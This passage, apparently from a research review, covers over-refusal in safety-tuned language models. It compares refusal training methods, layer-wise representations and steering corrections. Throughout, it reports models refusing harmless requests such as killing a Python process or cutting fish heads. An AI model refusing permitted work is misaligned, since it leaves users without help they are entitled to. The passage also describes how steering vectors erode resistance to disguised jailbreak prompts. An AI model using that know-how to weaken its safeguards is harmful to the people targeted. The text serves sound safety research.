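If harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful become hard to tell apart inside the model, the layer where this happens could show whether the model misreads the harmless prompts or reads them correctly and still refuses. Chen and colleagues plotted the last-token hidden states of the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat in two dimensions. Harmful and ambiguous harmless prompts were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in deeper layers. A similar plot for Llama-2-13B-Chat showed the separation at layer 14.

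Two-dimensional plots can hide differences, so Chen and colleagues also trained a probe on the full hidden states of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The probability that it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one rose from 61% at layer 1 to 86% at layer 13, then fell to 74% at layer 17 and 68% at layer 29. The probe therefore separated the two kinds less well in the later layers, but still better than chance (50%).

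Lu and colleagues had less success separating the two kinds of prompt in their own fine-tuned models. They used an algorithm to divide the XSTest prompts into two clusters without the labels, and the clusters matched the labels for less than 76% of the prompts at every layer. The results are compatible because clustering groups prompts by the largest differences between their hidden states, which may concern subject or form, while a probe can detect a smaller difference that correlates with harm.

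The peak at layer 13 fits the decision hypothesis, since information that distinguished many of these prompts from harmful ones was available there and less of it was available in later layers. But the later overlap could be a consequence of refusing, because differences between two prompts matter less in the last layers once the model is about to give both the same apology.

Llama-2-7B-Chat refused about 74% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset and 45% of those in PHTest, the two sources of the ambiguous prompts in the plots. The ambiguous group therefore probably contained both refused and answered prompts, which Chen and colleagues did not separate. Separating them would help test whether the overlap comes from the model preparing to refuse. If it does, only the refused prompts should move towards the harmful group after layer 13. If the answered prompts move too, the later layers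 are losing the distinction between ambiguous and harmful prompts for some other reason. Even then, the same overlap might already exist in base Llama-2-7B.

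## Does the method of refusal training matter?

Which harmless prompts a model refuses may depend on how it learned to refuse, as well as on what those prompts share with harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) with three methods each, then compared the models' replies and internal computation.

### Three ways to teach refusal

Plain imitation used 16,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Reasoning training also worked by imitation, but its examples included written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third method, *odds ratio preference optimisation* (ORPO), gives the model a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ to each prompt and minimises

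$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y^+\mid x) \;-\; \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^+\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^-\mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

*P* is the model's probability for a reply, averaged over its tokens, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred reply, and the second trains it to favour that reply over the rejected one. Nguyen and colleagues set β to 0.1, which keeps the second term small. If *P* is 0.2 for the preferred reply and 0.1 for the rejected one, the first term adds 1.61 to the loss and the second adds 0.04. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) likewise describes ORPO as supervised learning combined with a preference term.

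The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused, and the share of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT that got a harmful answer. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts are disguised to evade refusals. StrongREJECT includes both direct requests and requests disguised in six ways.

| Model and training | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT |
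|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 6.0% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| Llama, imitation | 59.6% | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama, reasoning | 42.8% | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama, ORPO | 34.4% | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma, base | 0.4% | 59.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemma, imitation | 36.0% | 44.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning | 0.8% | 38.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 31.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, base | 17.2% | 51.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen, imitation | 62.4% | 35.3% | 7.4% |
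| Qwen, reasoning | 24.0% | 36.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 32.0% | 18.8% | 3.8% |

Plain imitation did worst on XSTest in all three models, and it didn't provide extra safety. Reasoning training and ORPO reduced both over-refusal and harmful answers, apart from a small and statistically insignificant rise in harmful answers for Qwen on WildJailbreak. A different refusal threshold alone can't explain these results, because raising the threshold would have increased harmful answers.

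After reasoning training, Gemma refused only 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, but it gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so its low refusal rate is weak evidence of good judgement. The ORPO version gave harmful answers to only 3.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts but refused far more of the safe ones in XSTest. XSTest's safe prompts are short, plainly worded questions, so a model could learn to handle those and still miss a harmful request hidden in a story. Nguyen and colleagues used only the 250 safe prompts, and XSTest's 200 harmful counterparts would have made a fairer comparison.

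The choice between reasoning training and ORPO is less clear outside Gemma. Their 95% confidence intervals on XSTest overlap in both Llama and Qwen, and those intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, not for variation between training runs. Even without retraining, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refused to answered when the researchers ran the Gemma ORPO model a second time.

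Over-refusals were counted by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This was better than using LlamaGuard, the classifier that judged harmful answers, because LlamaGuard looks for unsafe content and a refusal is safe. It found no over-refusal in the imitation-trained Gemma, where the phrase search found 36%. But the phrase search misses refusals in unusual wording, which a model trained to explain itself may be more likely to produce. Some of the gap between 36% and 0.8% could therefore come from the counting method.

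The training data also differed. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, while the other two methods used 20,000 prompts. The reasoning examples came from Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), who had GPT-4o write them for *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. GPT-4o wrote reasoning for ordinary instructions as well as safety prompts, so reasoning training also gave the models more information about what makes a request harmless. The researchers switched on Qwen's built-in thinking mode only for the reasoning version. We therefore can't attribute every difference in the table to the training objective.

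### A different direction, or a later refusal?

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Imitation, ORPO and reasoning training all moved this direction away from the base model's, and each moved it differently. In every model, the imitation and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning direction. ORPO's large imitation term may explain part of this similarity.

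The training method also affected how the signal's strength changed across layers. After imitation or ORPO, the gap between the average harmful and harmless hidden states, relative to their length, peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama's 32 and layers 22 to 30 of Qwen's 36, then declined. After reasoning training, it rose gradually in both models, without a sharp peak. Gemma was an exception for ORPO, with the signal strongest in the late layers.

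Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning training installs a distinct pathway for refusal, but a simpler explanation is the timing of the refusal. A model trained by plain imitation or ORPO begins its answer straight after the prompt, so the hidden state there has to favour either an apology or an answer. The reasoning-trained Gemma starts its reply with the same thinking marker whether or not the request is harmful, and refuses only later. A direction measured at the end of the prompt would then capture less of the model's immediate tendency to apologise, even if the model processed the request in exactly the same way. Weng and colleagues similarly found that the refusal signal in Qwen's reasoning models stayed weak until the answer began. Measuring all three versions at the start of the final answer would help separate the two explanations.

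### Copying hidden states between prompts

A direction shows how prompts differ, but some of those differences may not affect the reply. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the layers that do affect it using *activation patching*, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a harmful prompt and a harmless one and saved the hidden states. Then they ran the harmful prompt again, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the harmless prompt's, and let the remaining layers run.

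Let *M* be the score of the likeliest refusing word minus the score of the likeliest complying word. The effect of patching layer ℓ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

If *M* is 4 for the harmful prompt, −4 for the harmless one and 2 after patching, the effect is (2 − 4)/(−4 − 4) = 0.25, so the patch has moved the model a quarter of the way towards answering. An effect of 1 means the model responds as it would to the harmless prompt.

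For all three methods, the effect was greatest in the late layers. The last layer's hidden state at the final token determines the next word, so copying it must produce an effect of 1 however the model was trained. Earlier layers are therefore more useful for comparing the methods. In Llama, the curves for imitation and ORPO were similar, with the effect lowest at layer 12 and rising from there.

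The effect was already positive at the first layer in every trained model except the reasoning version of Gemma. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned concepts of harm during pretraining. They may be right, but they report patching only for the trained models, and a hidden state so early in the network mostly reflects wording.

They next patched individual attention heads and MLPs in the five layers with the largest effects. A positive score means that a component supports refusal, and a negative score means that it opposes refusal. In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 opposed refusal after imitation (−0.33), reasoning training (−0.20) and ORPO (−0.15). After reasoning training, the MLP in Llama's last layer had by far the largest effect (+0.90). In Gemma, after imitation or ORPO, every component tested supported refusal by a similar amount (+0.24 to +0.47).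 After reasoning training, Gemma's largest effects came from one MLP that opposed refusal (−0.44) and another that supported it (+0.25).

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma over-refuses after imitation and ORPO because so many components push toward refusal. But Llama refused even more of the harmless prompts after imitation, despite having a strong component that opposed refusal. The paired prompts were also all plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so the patching results don't show which components respond to "kill" in a question about Python.

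### Training a model that already refuses

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found much more continuity. They started from models that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

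Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, so DPO rewards changes relative to what the model already did. ORPO does not use a reference model.

The researchers computed a refusal vector in each starting model and checked whether it still steered the model after DPO. They also tested a vector recomputed from the trained model, because a weak response to the original could have meant either that the model no longer relied on any single direction or that the direction had rotated. In four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the two vectors worked about equally well in most cases.

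That held for plain DPO and for most of the variants tested, including one that dropped training pairs in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused, and another that added a loss term based on how strongly each reply activated the refusal direction. The exception pushed the model's hidden states away from refusal while it learned the preferred replies, so that it had to compensate. After this training, neither the old vector nor a new one steered the model towards compliance as effectively.

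Plain DPO still changed behaviour considerably:

| Model | Harmful responses, before and after DPO | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7%, 21.7% | 88.8%, 98.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 12.0%, 13.2% | 89.6%, 98.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 9.0%, 14.3% | 90.0%, 100% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4%, 19.7% | 88.4%, 97.6% |

All four models became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, while the old refusal vector still worked. The decision hypothesis predicts this if the refusal threshold rises, but the result isn't proof, because a vector can keep its effect on later layers while individual prompts move along it. A higher threshold also can't explain every variant. After the researchers dropped 5% of the training pairs, OLMo-3-7B gave fewer harmful responses than before DPO (5.8%) and answered more harmless prompts (93.2%). However, they chose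 the best setting for each variant using results on these tests, which tends to make the variant look better than it is.

The models' starting points may explain much of the contrast with Nguyen and colleagues' results. A base model has only a weak link between recognising harm and refusing, so each of Nguyen and colleagues' methods had to build most of it, and different data and losses could build it differently. Bhalla and colleagues' models already had a working link that DPO only needed to adjust. Labunets's OLMo-2-1B results fit this explanation, because the refusal direction changed little during the DPO and reinforcement learning that followed supervised fine-tuning. Those stages also used different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one method.

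The two groups also measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared angles between directions, while Bhalla and colleagues tested whether a vector still worked. A direction can rotate a lot and still cause refusals, as Joad and colleagues showed with eleven directions. Using the same preference data to apply ORPO and DPO to a base model and to an imitation-trained copy of it would show how much the starting model matters. If the starting model determines the result, both methods should preserve the copy's direction but not the base model's.

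Even starting models that look alike can respond differently to the same training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused harmful prompts at closely matched rates, but those rates diverged after the same DPO training. A developer who tests only the fine-tuned model could miss a difference that affects how it responds to DPO.

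The preference data matters too. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, the preferred replies were refusals of harmful requests. DPO on this data after supervised fine-tuning reduced over-refusal to 11%, and the models still refused every harmful test prompt. However, 94% to 95% of the refusals were in poor Hausa, because DPO rewards a reply for being preferred to the alternative, regardless of its quality.

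### Does written reasoning improve the reading?

The reasoning-trained Gemma answered a question that Llama 2 had failed to answer, about where to buy a can of Coke. It called this "a straightforward inquiry about the availability of a commonly used product". The reasoning-trained Llama, asked for misleading posts in coded language, reasoned that the request was safe and wrote them. In both cases the model's response matched its written verdict, but this doesn't show that the verdict caused the response.

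Training on explanations could reduce over-refusal just by removing a shortcut. In Kim and Kim's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when every training reply to a harmful prompt opened with a stock refusal before the explanation. It answered 71% when the replies gave only the explanation, and 80% when the explanation named the specific request. It complied with at most 6% of the harmful prompts in each of two tests. The replies were judged by a language model that had been checked against human ratings and also counted partial refusals, so the gains can't be an artifact of detecting refusals with a list of phrases.

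Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation brought the figure back down to 44%. A fixed opening on the replies to harmful prompts was evidently enough to cause most of the drop, even when it didn't contain a refusal. Gemma's reasoning replies open the same way for harmful and harmless requests, so their first token can't become a signal of harm.

Kim and Kim also tested which words in a prompt most affected the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply. After training with stock refusals, risky words such as "kill" had the most influence in 61% of the XSTest prompts they inspected, and words that carried the prompt's meaning had the most in 9%. After training on explanations alone, the words that carried the meaning had the most influence in 99%. This result comes closest to showing that the form of the training replies can change how a model reads a prompt. But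 after stock-refusal training, the first word largely determines whether the model refuses, whereas an explanation can begin in many ways. Risky words could therefore have less influence on the first word even if the model still reads the prompt as equally harmful.

In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, that reasoning affects whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models write five pieces of reasoning for each prompt and five answers from each piece. Answers that followed the same reasoning agreed much more often than answers to the same prompt in general, so the models had not always decided whether to refuse before they began to reason.

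Reasoning can affect the outcome without being careful. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined prompts where the reasoning made the most difference. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. GPT-OSS-20B, which had reinforcement learning and explicit safety training, settled on an outcome more gradually. The models also differ in size and design, so we can't attribute the contrast to the training method alone. Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning models also learned by imitation, and they could have the same weakness.

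A model's reasoning can also disagree with its answer. Hu and colleagues examined cases where their own reasoning-trained models had produced harmful content, and about 15% paired correct reasoning with an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning with a safe one. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) argues that reasoning in current open models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made, and that reinforcement learning has only partly reduced over-refusal. Its evidence is that four models seldom explored harmful ideas when reasoning about 1,000 harmful prompts, and seldom recovered when they did. Those prompts were unambiguous, so a model that identified the harm at once and refused would have shown the same pattern.

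Other reasoning-based methods have made over-refusal much worse. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts before further safety training, 41.2% after SafePath and 36.4% after STAR-1, two kinds of safety training designed for reasoning models. In one example from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained with STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed", while a model trained to reason in a different structure recognised the harmless intent. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that SafeChain reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones, while R2D did the reverse, so teaching a model to write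 about safety before it answers is evidently not enough by itself to achieve both goals.

Researchers could test whether reasoning training improves how a model reads prompts by comparing Nguyen and colleagues' imitation and reasoning models on XSTest's matched pairs. They would measure each prompt's relative position, from 0 (average harmless) to 1 (average harmful), at the last token of the instruction, before the model writes anything. Suppose the imitation model puts the question about killing a Python process at 0.5 and the one about killing a person at 0.9. If the reasoning model puts them at 0.2 and 0.9, its training has improved how it reads the prompt itself. If it also puts them at 0.5 and 0.9 but answers the Python question, the improvement comes later, either because the model revises its reading as it writes or because it decides differently.

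Measuring the score again after the model's reasoning would help separate those two possibilities, but the probe could simply detect the word "safe" in the model's text. To avoid this, the researchers would need to supply reasoning that describes each request accurately without saying whether it is safe. If the Python question's score then fell while the other question's stayed high, the model would have revised its reading. If the Python question's score stayed at 0.5 and the model answered anyway, the training would have changed only the decision to answer.

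## Can over-refusal be corrected in a running model without weakening safeguards?

Without retraining a model, developers can change how often it refuses by steering it, which means altering its hidden states each time it runs. The aim is for the model to answer the Python question but still refuse to help kill a person.

Steering of this kind can use only the distinctions the model already makes. Suppose the later layers refuse when a hidden state *h* extends far enough along a direction *u*. Adding a fixed vector *c* to the hidden state gives

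$$(h + c)\cdot u = h\cdot u + c\cdot u.$$

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the addition has the same effect as moving the refusal threshold. That is enough if the only problem is that the threshold is too low. But if the model misreads a harmless prompt and scores it higher than a harmful one, any addition large enough to stop it refusing the harmless prompt will also stop it refusing the harmful one.

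Removing a direction can be more selective. If $\hat w$ is a direction of length 1, taking away the part of *h* that lies along it gives

$$\big(h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w\big)\cdot u = h\cdot u - (h\cdot\hat w)(\hat w\cdot u).$$

The size of the correction now depends on the prompt, through $h\cdot\hat w$. Wrongly refused prompts can lose more of their refusal signal than harmful ones if their hidden states have a larger component along $\hat w$. The model must still represent the two kinds of prompt differently. If it gave "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" the same hidden states, every correction would affect both equally.

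### Separating the two refusal vectors

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in the model's hidden states that is present for wrongly refused prompts but not for harmful ones. They subtracted the average hidden state of 128 ordinary harmless prompts from that of 128 ambiguous harmless prompts. They took the ambiguous prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and kept only those for which the model gave refusing words more than half the probability at the start of its reply.

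Removing the resulting vector *w* as it stood did not work. Llama-2-7B-Chat went from answering 14.8% of the hard OR-Bench prompts to answering all of them, but the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. Since mistaken and correct refusals partly share a signal, this is not surprising. The researchers therefore subtracted from *w* its overlap with *v*, the vector for correct refusals scaled to length 1:

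$$w' = w - \lambda\,(v\cdot w)\,v.$$

With λ at 1, *w′* is at right angles to *v*, and removing it from a hidden state leaves the part along *v* untouched.

In two dimensions, let *v* be (1, 0) and *w* be (3, 4). Their dot product is 3, so *w′* is (0, 4). Suppose the model refuses any prompt whose two coordinates add up to more than 4. A harmful prompt is at (6, 1) and an ambiguous harmless one is at (2, 5). Both pairs of coordinates add up to 7, so the model refuses both prompts. Removing the part along *w′* moves them to (6, 0) and (2, 0), and the model refuses only the harmful one. Removing the part along the original *w* instead would move them to about (3.4, −2.5) and (−1.1, 0.8), and the model would answer both.

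The correction does not help when the model misreads a harmless prompt as harmful. If the model perceives as much harm in a harmless question as in the harmful prompt, and so places it at (6, 5), the correction moves it to (6, 0). The harmful prompt ended up at the same point, so the model still refuses. By design, the method does not correct mistaken refusals that run along the direction for correct ones.

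The table shows results before and after the correction, with λ set to 1. The difficult XSTest prompts are 66 safe ones that Llama-2-7B-Chat was especially likely to refuse, and the harmful prompts are the 100 in JailbreakBench.

| Model | Refused, OR-Bench hard subset | Refused, difficult XSTest prompts | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.2%, 34.4% | 86.4%, 57.6% | 3%, 5% |
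| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 94.5%, 73.3% | 75.7%, 65.2% | 2%, 4% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 95.3%, 69.5% | 59.1%, 48.5% | 5%, 5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72.7%, 52.4% | 13.6%, 6.1% | 4%, 6% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 39.1%, 25.8% | 43.9%, 42.4% | 5%, 5% |

Over-refusal fell in every model, and a two-point rise in the last column represents only two prompts. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most about one point. Developers can also build the correction into the weights, so it requires no extra computation.

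The improvement was largest on OR-Bench, the benchmark the vector came from. On the difficult XSTest prompts, Gemma answered only one more than before. On OKTest, another set of safe questions, the share answered fell by one percentage point for both Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-70B.

### The price of a fish recipe

After full orthogonalisation, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused one XSTest question, which asked how to cut the heads off some fish the user was cooking. Its reply described this as unsafe and unhygienic. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusal to a feature for violence that the question shares with harmful requests, because the correction preserves whatever the two have in common.

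Lowering λ leaves some of the shared part in *w′*, so removing *w′* has a stronger effect. At λ = 0.8, the model opened with "I'm happy to help", then warned that beheading could harm the fish's health and suggested filleting instead. The researchers detected refusals by their opening phrases, so this reply would count as an answer, and the figures may slightly understate over-refusal. The model gave instructions only at λ = 0.6.

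The same setting weakened the model's safeguards considerably:

| Setting for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.8% | 3% |
| λ = 1 | 65.6% | 5% |
| λ = 0.8 | 89.8% | 9% |
| λ = 0.6 | 96.1% | 24% |

Wang and colleagues consider 0.8 a good trade-off for this model. But it triples the share of harmful prompts the model answers, and many developers would not accept that in a public product.

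Adding a small amount of the correct-refusal vector can restore some of the lost safety. When the researchers did this while keeping λ at 0.6, the model answered 75% of the hard OR-Bench prompts and 4% of the harmful ones, both better than with full orthogonalisation alone. But accuracy on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 44.9% to 42.6%, so the researchers prefer removing a vector to adding one.

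Lowering λ in Llama-2-13B-Chat, by contrast, made it answer many more ambiguous prompts, while it still rarely answered harmful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the decision hypothesis: heavy safety training had pushed this model's boundary to an extreme, so loosening it leads the model to answer ambiguous prompts well before harmful ones.

Their search across layers also hints that mistaken refusals arise late in the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most effective vectors for correct refusals were concentrated at layer 13 of 32, while those for mistaken refusals were mostly at layer 24 once λ reached 0.6. But the researchers ranked vectors by their effect on the first word of the reply, which may favour late layers, where the model is about to choose that word.

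### Steering fewer prompts, or fewer features

A single steering vector applied to every prompt is poorly suited to correcting mistaken refusals if they vary by task, as they did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SafeConstellations, a method presented at the ACL conference in 2026, steers only on tasks prone to over-refusal. Under such a rule, that Llama model would be steered on translation but not on word shuffling. Any damage from steering would then be limited to the tasks that need it.

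A correction applied to all translation requests carries little risk, but one for rephrasing would still need to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, because the rephrased text can itself do harm. If task-specific steering works for translation, it suggests that the model treated the text's content as the user's aim. The model could have represented both the text and the task accurately but combined them badly, an error that isn't clearly one of reading or of decision.

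In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, Deng, Nie and colleagues (2025) added sparse autoencoder features to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured how often the model then gave harmful replies and how often it over-refused. The features that made it refuse more harmless prompts concerned political content, blame and other negative or sensitive topics. Those that made it comply with harmful requests included features for non-English characters and for symbols that express strong emotion. A third group, mostly about sentence structure, kept both kinds of error low.

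According to *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, adding one feature from the last group reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and worked better than earlier vectors that mix many features. Some features in a large search will score well by luck, so performance on new prompts matters more than the ranking.

It is odd that a feature for sentence structure helps, since it has no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous. If the model had misread the Python question, the fix would probably involve features for software or harmless intent. The sentence-structure feature may just make an ordinary answer more likely than an apology, which would correct the model's decision without changing how it reads the question. However, the labels are interpretations, and a feature that researchers describe as structural could also carry information about the kind of request.

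Features for refusal itself seem harder to adjust without side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes strengthening such features to make a model safer. The model became better at resisting attempts to evade its refusals, but it performed worse on several benchmarks of general ability, so a feature labeled as refusal may affect other behavior too. This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues' result, since they strengthened different features for a different purpose.

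### Using the model's own judgement as a filter

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harmfulness measurements, classifies a prompt by whether its hidden state is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It does not change the hidden states. The researchers propose a system that cuts off the model's response when Latent Guard detects an unsafe prompt. Otherwise, the model should answer.

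A model that refuses the Python question will still refuse it after the guard classifies it as harmless, so something else must produce the answer. One option is to steer the model only on prompts that the guard passes. SCANS, an earlier method, also combines a classifier with steering. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 91.8% of XSTest's safe prompts with SCANS and 85.2% with the orthogonalised vector. With SCANS, however, it also answered 6.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with none for the vector, and scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (40.5% against 47.2%).

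Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify harmful content. The test cases included harmless prompts that the models had refused and harmful ones they had answered. Latent Guard was competitive overall, and the researchers report that it did especially well on wrongly refused harmless prompts and on harmful prompts that use persuasion. On the persuasion prompts, the version built on Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

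The guard's success on wrongly refused prompts adds little independent evidence that the models had read them correctly. It is largely the earlier clustering result again, because the guard relies on the same internal grouping by harmfulness. The comparison with Llama Guard 3 adds the practical finding that a model's own hidden states can be a better guide than a separate classifier to whether the model should have answered.

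A guard of this kind repeats any error in how the model represents a prompt. If the model represents the Python question as violent, Latent Guard will flag it and the model will still refuse. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a system that steers the model toward answering whatever the guard passes would do the same for a harmful prompt misjudged as harmless. Chua and colleagues found that attempts to evade refusals can suppress both the harmfulness and the refusal directions before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some kinds of evasion, so how well the guard works depends on the kind of evasion.

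### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Most studies of steering check that the model still writes fluently and scores well on general tests, and a few also check that it refuses plainly harmful prompts. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, also tested whether the steered model still refuses disguised harmful prompts. They put each of 25 preambles, written by people trying to evade refusals, in front of each of 100 harmful prompts, which gave 2,500 test cases.

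They compared five ways of computing a correction, including Wang and colleagues' orthogonalised vector, on four instruction-tuned models. This time the vectors came from PHTest, another set of ambiguous harmless prompts, so OR-Bench tested how well the vectors generalised. The table gives results before and after steering with the orthogonalised vector. They used Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's classifier, to judge the replies to harmful prompts.

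| Model | Refused, OR-Bench hard subset | Safe replies, plain harmful prompts | Safe replies, disguised harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57%, 0% | 97%, 94% | 55%, 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48%, 13% | 88%, 93% | 60%, 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36%, 8% | 95%, 96% | 92%, 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65%, 45% | 92%, 96% | 60%, 50% |

After the correction, Llama-3.1-8B's safe replies to disguised harmful prompts fell by almost half. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have missed this, because the results on the first two measures looked excellent and knowledge scores stayed within two points of where they started.

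The orthogonalised vector was one of the less damaging methods. All five methods lowered resistance to disguised prompts in all four models, and those that reduced over-refusal most tended to do the most damage. A vector taken from a linear probe cut Llama-3.1-8B's resistance from 55% to 25%. Only one method, which optimised the vector directly for helpful replies, did serious harm that a general test could detect. It lowered Qwen's knowledge score by 29 points.

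Llama-3.1-8B's 0% refusal rate on OR-Bench is also imperfect, because the steered model must have answered any mislabelled prompts in the hard subset that deserved refusal.

A shift in the refusal threshold would produce the whole pattern. Suppose the threshold is 5, a plainly harmful prompt scores 9, the same request in disguise scores 5.5, and an ambiguous harmless prompt scores 5.2. The model refuses all three. If the threshold is raised to 6, the model answers the harmless prompt and still refuses the plainly harmful one, but it also answers the disguised request. A test that uses only prompts scoring 9 would not detect this.

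Goyal and Daumé offer a similar explanation from hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the last token and layer 20, disguised harmful prompts lay much closer to harmless prompts than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer any prompt in that region will also make it more likely to answer the disguised harmful ones. However, their plot shows only the two main dimensions of variation. It also uses the last token, where prompts grouped by whether the model would refuse in the models Zhao and colleagues studied. The disguised prompts might therefore look harmless there because the model is about to answer them, even if its hidden states a few tokens earlier registered the harm.

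Including correctly refused harmful prompts in the calculation didn't solve the problem. The researchers ran four of the methods with and without them, and the results were similar. Those prompts were all plainly worded, as were the ones used to choose the steering strength. An obvious next step is to add disguised prompts when choosing the strength, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not extend to disguises nobody has thought of yet.

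### What a working correction says about the fault

When asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, Llama-2-7B-Chat at first declined to give instructions on "harmful or violent activities". After Wang and colleagues removed a vector orthogonal to the one for correct refusals, the model explained how to find the switch. Because this change was enough, the original model could evidently already recognize the harmless meaning. Its refusal could be explained by either a low threshold for refusing or a learned link between "kill" and an apology.

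A misreading could also explain this result. The researchers removed the vector at every layer and every token, including the word "kill". This could have stopped the model from representing the question as violent, before any decision about the reply. A narrower test would remove the vector only after the last token of the instruction. If the model still answered, the change must have come after it had processed the whole request.

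Steering can also hide a misreading without correcting it. If training has raised a harmless prompt's score but left it below those of plainly harmful prompts, a higher refusal threshold produces the right reply to both kinds, and the problem would look completely fixed on a benchmark. The model would still represent the harmless prompt as far too dangerous, and it would now answer disguised harmful requests that score between the old threshold and the new one. It would have kept refusing those requests if the harmless prompt's score had been corrected instead. A successful correction is therefore weak evidence that the model read the prompt correctly all along. Reduced resistance to disguised prompts doesn't show that the model misread it, either, because raising the threshold lets some of them through in both cases.

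Failures are also hard to interpret because the fault may lie in the vector rather than in how the model reads the prompt. When Wang and colleagues removed the original vector from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model answered nearly half of the harmful prompts, which could have suggested that it couldn't tell them from ambiguous ones. But when they used an orthogonalised vector computed from the same prompts, the model answered about half of the hard OR-Bench prompts and very few harmful ones. The model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of prompt, but the first vector had failed to separate them. The model still refused some prompts after the better correction, including the one about the fish. These are the most likely misreadings, but the model could equally be reading them correctly and refusing them through the same late signal it uses for real threats.

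## Can over-refusal be trained away without weakening safeguards?

Steering can use only the distinctions a model already makes. If a model represents "kill a Python process" and "kill a person" in much the same way, further training might teach it to distinguish them. Researchers have based training methods on several explanations of over-refusal. Some methods separate the representations of harmful and harmless prompts, while others change the training data or restrict how training can update the model.

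### Pulling the two kinds of prompt apart

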